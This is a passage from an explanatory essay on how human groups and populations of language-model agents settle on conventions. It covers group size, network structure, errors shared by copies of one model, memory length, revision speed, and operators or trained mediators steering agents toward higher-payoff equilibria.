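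Group size can also outweigh people's preference for the efficient outcome. Lim and Neary describe an experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil in which a group's payoff depended on its least ambitious member. Groups above a certain size consistently settled on the inferior, safe equilibrium. That game resembles the ten-agent stag hunt described earlier, where a single defector spoils the hunt, but differs from the formats game, where an agent on A still earns something from each partner that also uses A.

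When conventions have equal payoffs, the network connecting people influences whether they agree on one. In *The spontaneous emergence of conventions*, Centola and Baronchelli (2015) had online groups of 24 to 96 people play a naming game in which pairs proposed names for a pictured face. Groups in which anyone could meet anyone converged on one name. When people had fixed neighbours, different names survived in different parts of the network. The simulated language-model agents in Passaro and colleagues' sparse networks nearly always agreed, but they had far longer to reach agreement. The human games lasted only a few dozen rounds, so some of the divided groups might also have agreed with more time.

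### Errors shared by copies of one model

Counting mistakes assumes that errors are independent. This was roughly true of people in the Zurich experiments, where Mäs and Nax found little clustering of errors among neighbours. It is much less likely to be true of copies of one model, because an ambiguous instruction that misleads one copy will tend to mislead others that receive it. Using several models may not solve the problem, since models from three developers nearly always picked the same letter when given the same naming-game history.

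Shared errors could make a change of convention far more likely. Suppose 100 agents in the formats game consist of ten sets of ten copies, and the copies in a set always err together. Four sets erring in the same round are then enough to move the population from A to B. If each set errs in 1% of rounds, this happens about once in 500,000 rounds, an expected wait of about six days at one round per second. When all 100 agents erred independently, the chance was about 10<sup>−52</sup> per round. B is still harder to leave than A, but the difference shrinks from 20 individual errors to two joint errors.

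Shared errors can switch a group together in either direction, so they need not select the same convention as deliberate group moves, which favour A because every member has to gain. Shared reasoning is a better counterpart to deliberate moves. If each copy on B concludes that the others will reason as it does, all of them can switch to A without any messages. This belief holds only among copies, so an agent that applies it to a partner running a different model could end up alone on A, earning nothing.

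### Simultaneous revision and memory

Best responders who all revise at once can alternate between conventions forever. To test whether people do this, Mäs and Helbing linked each participant only to people assigned the other colour. Best responders who start on their own colours disagree with all their neighbours, so they all switch, disagree again and switch back. The logit model fitted to the same experiments also predicts that, with a bonus of 1, this cycle will outlast the 150 rounds. But participants broke out of it quickly in all seven sessions, and all three groups with the smaller bonus settled on one colour.

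People escaped because they deviated from best response at the right moment. Best response assumes that neighbours will repeat their last choice, and people could see that this was false. They played best response 96% of the time, but their rare deviations were concentrated where they changed the outcome.

A language-model agent could notice the same pattern only if its prompt included several rounds. Even then, identical copies might all wait or all switch again, and remain mismatched. An operator can avoid the problem by randomising when agents revise, which works whether or not they notice the pattern.

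The operator can also use the prompt to set the exact length of an agent's memory. Small changes in that length can have large effects, even when the payoffs stay the same. As with the small samples described earlier, B has a large advantage in the formats game if agents choose a best response to the last two plays they saw, and none if they remember three. With four, A must appear three times to be the best response and B only twice, so B's advantage returns.

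Longer memories tend to preserve the influence of past choices, and Dall'Asta finds that they can trap agents in poorly coordinated equilibria, as low randomness can. In Guo's model, when a population starts close to indifference, the outcome depends on a weighted average of its members' initial leanings. Under some conditions, agents that forget less and choose more accurately have more weight, and an accurate agent has more influence when the others are inaccurate. If language-model agents learn in a similar way, a few agents with long memories could determine which convention a mostly forgetful population adopts.

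### Payoffs stated in a prompt

Participants in the human experiments earned money that depended on their choices, an average of about 33 Swiss francs in Zurich. Language models are told about points but receive no payment. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 published studies in which language models made economic decisions. Four studies described a hypothetical reward for all tasks, two described one for some tasks and six mentioned none.

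Models seem to choose consistently even without real money at stake. Wang and colleagues measured how consistent choices were with maximising some preference, on a scale where 1 is perfect. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.000 when dividing points between two risky accounts, while averages for people in similar experiments range from 0.881 to 0.980. The models' preferences are less stable. Giving a model an occupation or another persona significantly changed its preferences but not its consistency. Replacing an open question with a list of answers changed the choices of all four models tested in about half of the behavioural games.

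This suggests that a capable model may have a low noise level but an adoption threshold that changes with the prompt. Low noise would make an established convention last longer, while a shift in the threshold could change which convention the population selects. The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025, so these effects could be larger or smaller in current models.

Imprecise perception also affects people's choices. In *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, Frydman and Nunnari (2025) found that people coordinated more often when the payoffs they encountered came from a narrower range. They attribute nearly half of the variability in behaviour to noise in how people process the game. In Carlsson and van Damme's argument, slight errors in observing payoffs lead players to the risk-dominant equilibrium. People plausibly make such errors. Agents that all receive the same exact payoff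 table, and know that they do, would not, so the argument gives them no reason to choose B. It does apply to deployed agents that have to estimate what each format is worth.

### Translation between formats

A, the more rewarding convention, can spread from a small group on some networks if supporting both formats takes little enough effort. Learning a second language or measuring system takes people substantial effort, whereas software can often convert one format into another with very little. The more rewarding convention should therefore spread more often among software agents than among people.

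This inference depends on good translation. A converter that loses some of format A's richer content reduces the payoff from using A with a partner on B. If translation is nearly perfect and takes almost no resources, the choice of format matters less, because agents lose little from a mismatch and have less reason to agree on one format.

### Larger groups and faster revision

Early work suggested that groups of language model agents can reach agreement only up to a certain size. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *Language Understanding as a Constraint on Consensus Size in LLM Societies*, studied agents that chose between two arbitrary options after seeing what everyone else had chosen. The agents' tendency to follow the majority weakened as groups grew, and beyond a critical size it was too weak to sustain agreement. The critical size grew exponentially with a model's score on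 language understanding, and for the best models of the time it was about ten times the size of typical informal human groups.

Later results do not show a general limit of this kind. Conformity did not weaken with group size in De Marzo and colleagues' 2026 study, and Passaro and colleagues' naming-game populations nearly always agreed, even with 100,000 agents. In the 2024 study, a larger group meant a longer list to read, while an agent in the naming game sees only a few recent partners however large the population is. The early limit may therefore reflect the difficulty of reading long lists more than the difficulty of reaching agreement in large populations.

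Software agents can also revise far more often than people. One revision per second is 86,400 per day, more than 400 times as many as in Lim and Neary's 200-round sessions. At this rate and a noise level of 0.625, 100 well-mixed agents would take about 17 minutes on average to move from A to B, and 200 agents would take about 13 hours. But 1,000 agents would still take longer than the age of the universe.

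Faster revision shortens the wait for the long-run outcome by a fixed factor, but when everyone deals with everyone, the wait grows exponentially with population size. In this example, going from one revision per day to one per second offsets only about 290 additional agents. On a ring, where the wait does not grow with the population, one revision per second brings the expected wait below half a minute. An operator of fast agents should therefore take the long-run prediction seriously for small groups and local networks, but not for large groups in which everyone deals with everyone.

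### Operators as selectors

Selection theorems take the revision rule and the starting point as given, but an operator of software agents can change both. The operator can tell them to use the format with the highest payoff if everyone used it, which replaces best response with payoff dominance. The operator can also clear the agents' memories and fill them with successful matches on A, which nobody can do to a human population. Ashery and colleagues did much the same when they set up conventions for their committed agents to overturn.

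A reset lasts only if the agents' own behaviour sustains it. If their choices are too noisy for A to persist, the operator has to keep intervening or remove the agents' ability to use B, in which case the agents are no longer selecting a convention.

An operator can also train a system to decide when to intervene. In *Learning to Mediate Equilibrium Selection in LLM Games* (ICML 2026), Liu, Riemer and colleagues report that unassisted language-model agents often coordinate on outcomes with low overall payoffs. Their mediator learns only from those overall payoffs, without access to the agents' internal workings. They trained one version to consider an intervention's effect on later rounds and another to consider only the current round.

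In standard two-player games, the version that considered later rounds did significantly better than always or never intervening. It matched middling hand-built mediators without being tuned to each game. Both versions learned to intervene only when agents had trouble coordinating. In a simulation of firms competing on price, where rewards arrive every round, the simpler version also matched hand-built rules.

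The mediator is a selection rule that an operator puts into practice. In the formats game, a mediator trained on total payoff would be rewarded for steering agents to A, even though B is risk-dominant. Its main weakness is sensitivity to the prompt, which also recurs in the other evidence on language models. It beat the best hand-built rule under the prompt that suited it best, but worked poorly when the prompt changed. An operator would need to retrain or at least retest it after rewording the agents' instructions. The operator also has to decide whose payoffs count, since an outcome that suits sellers in a price competition can be bad for buyers.

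When agents belong to different firms, no single operator controls them all, so the firms face a coordination problem, as they did with two protocols for communication between agents. IBM introduced the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) in March 2025, and Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A) the following month. Both projects later moved to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software. In August 2025 the foundation announced that ACP would merge into A2A. The ACP team wound down separate development and contributed its work to A2A. IBM's BeeAI platform, which ACP had been created to serve, also adopted A2A.

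Firms and their engineers made this choice, rather than agents trying both protocols and gradually adapting to whichever their partners used. The merger looks more like a group agreeing to move together than a series of individual best responses, and it avoided the period of mismatches that individual switching would have caused. It is not evidence that A2A was payoff-dominant or risk-dominant, because the firms could also weigh control over the standard, existing partnerships and the cost of maintaining two projects. Predicting the outcome would have required knowing the firms' payoffs and how they negotiated, and the agents' revision rule would have helped little.
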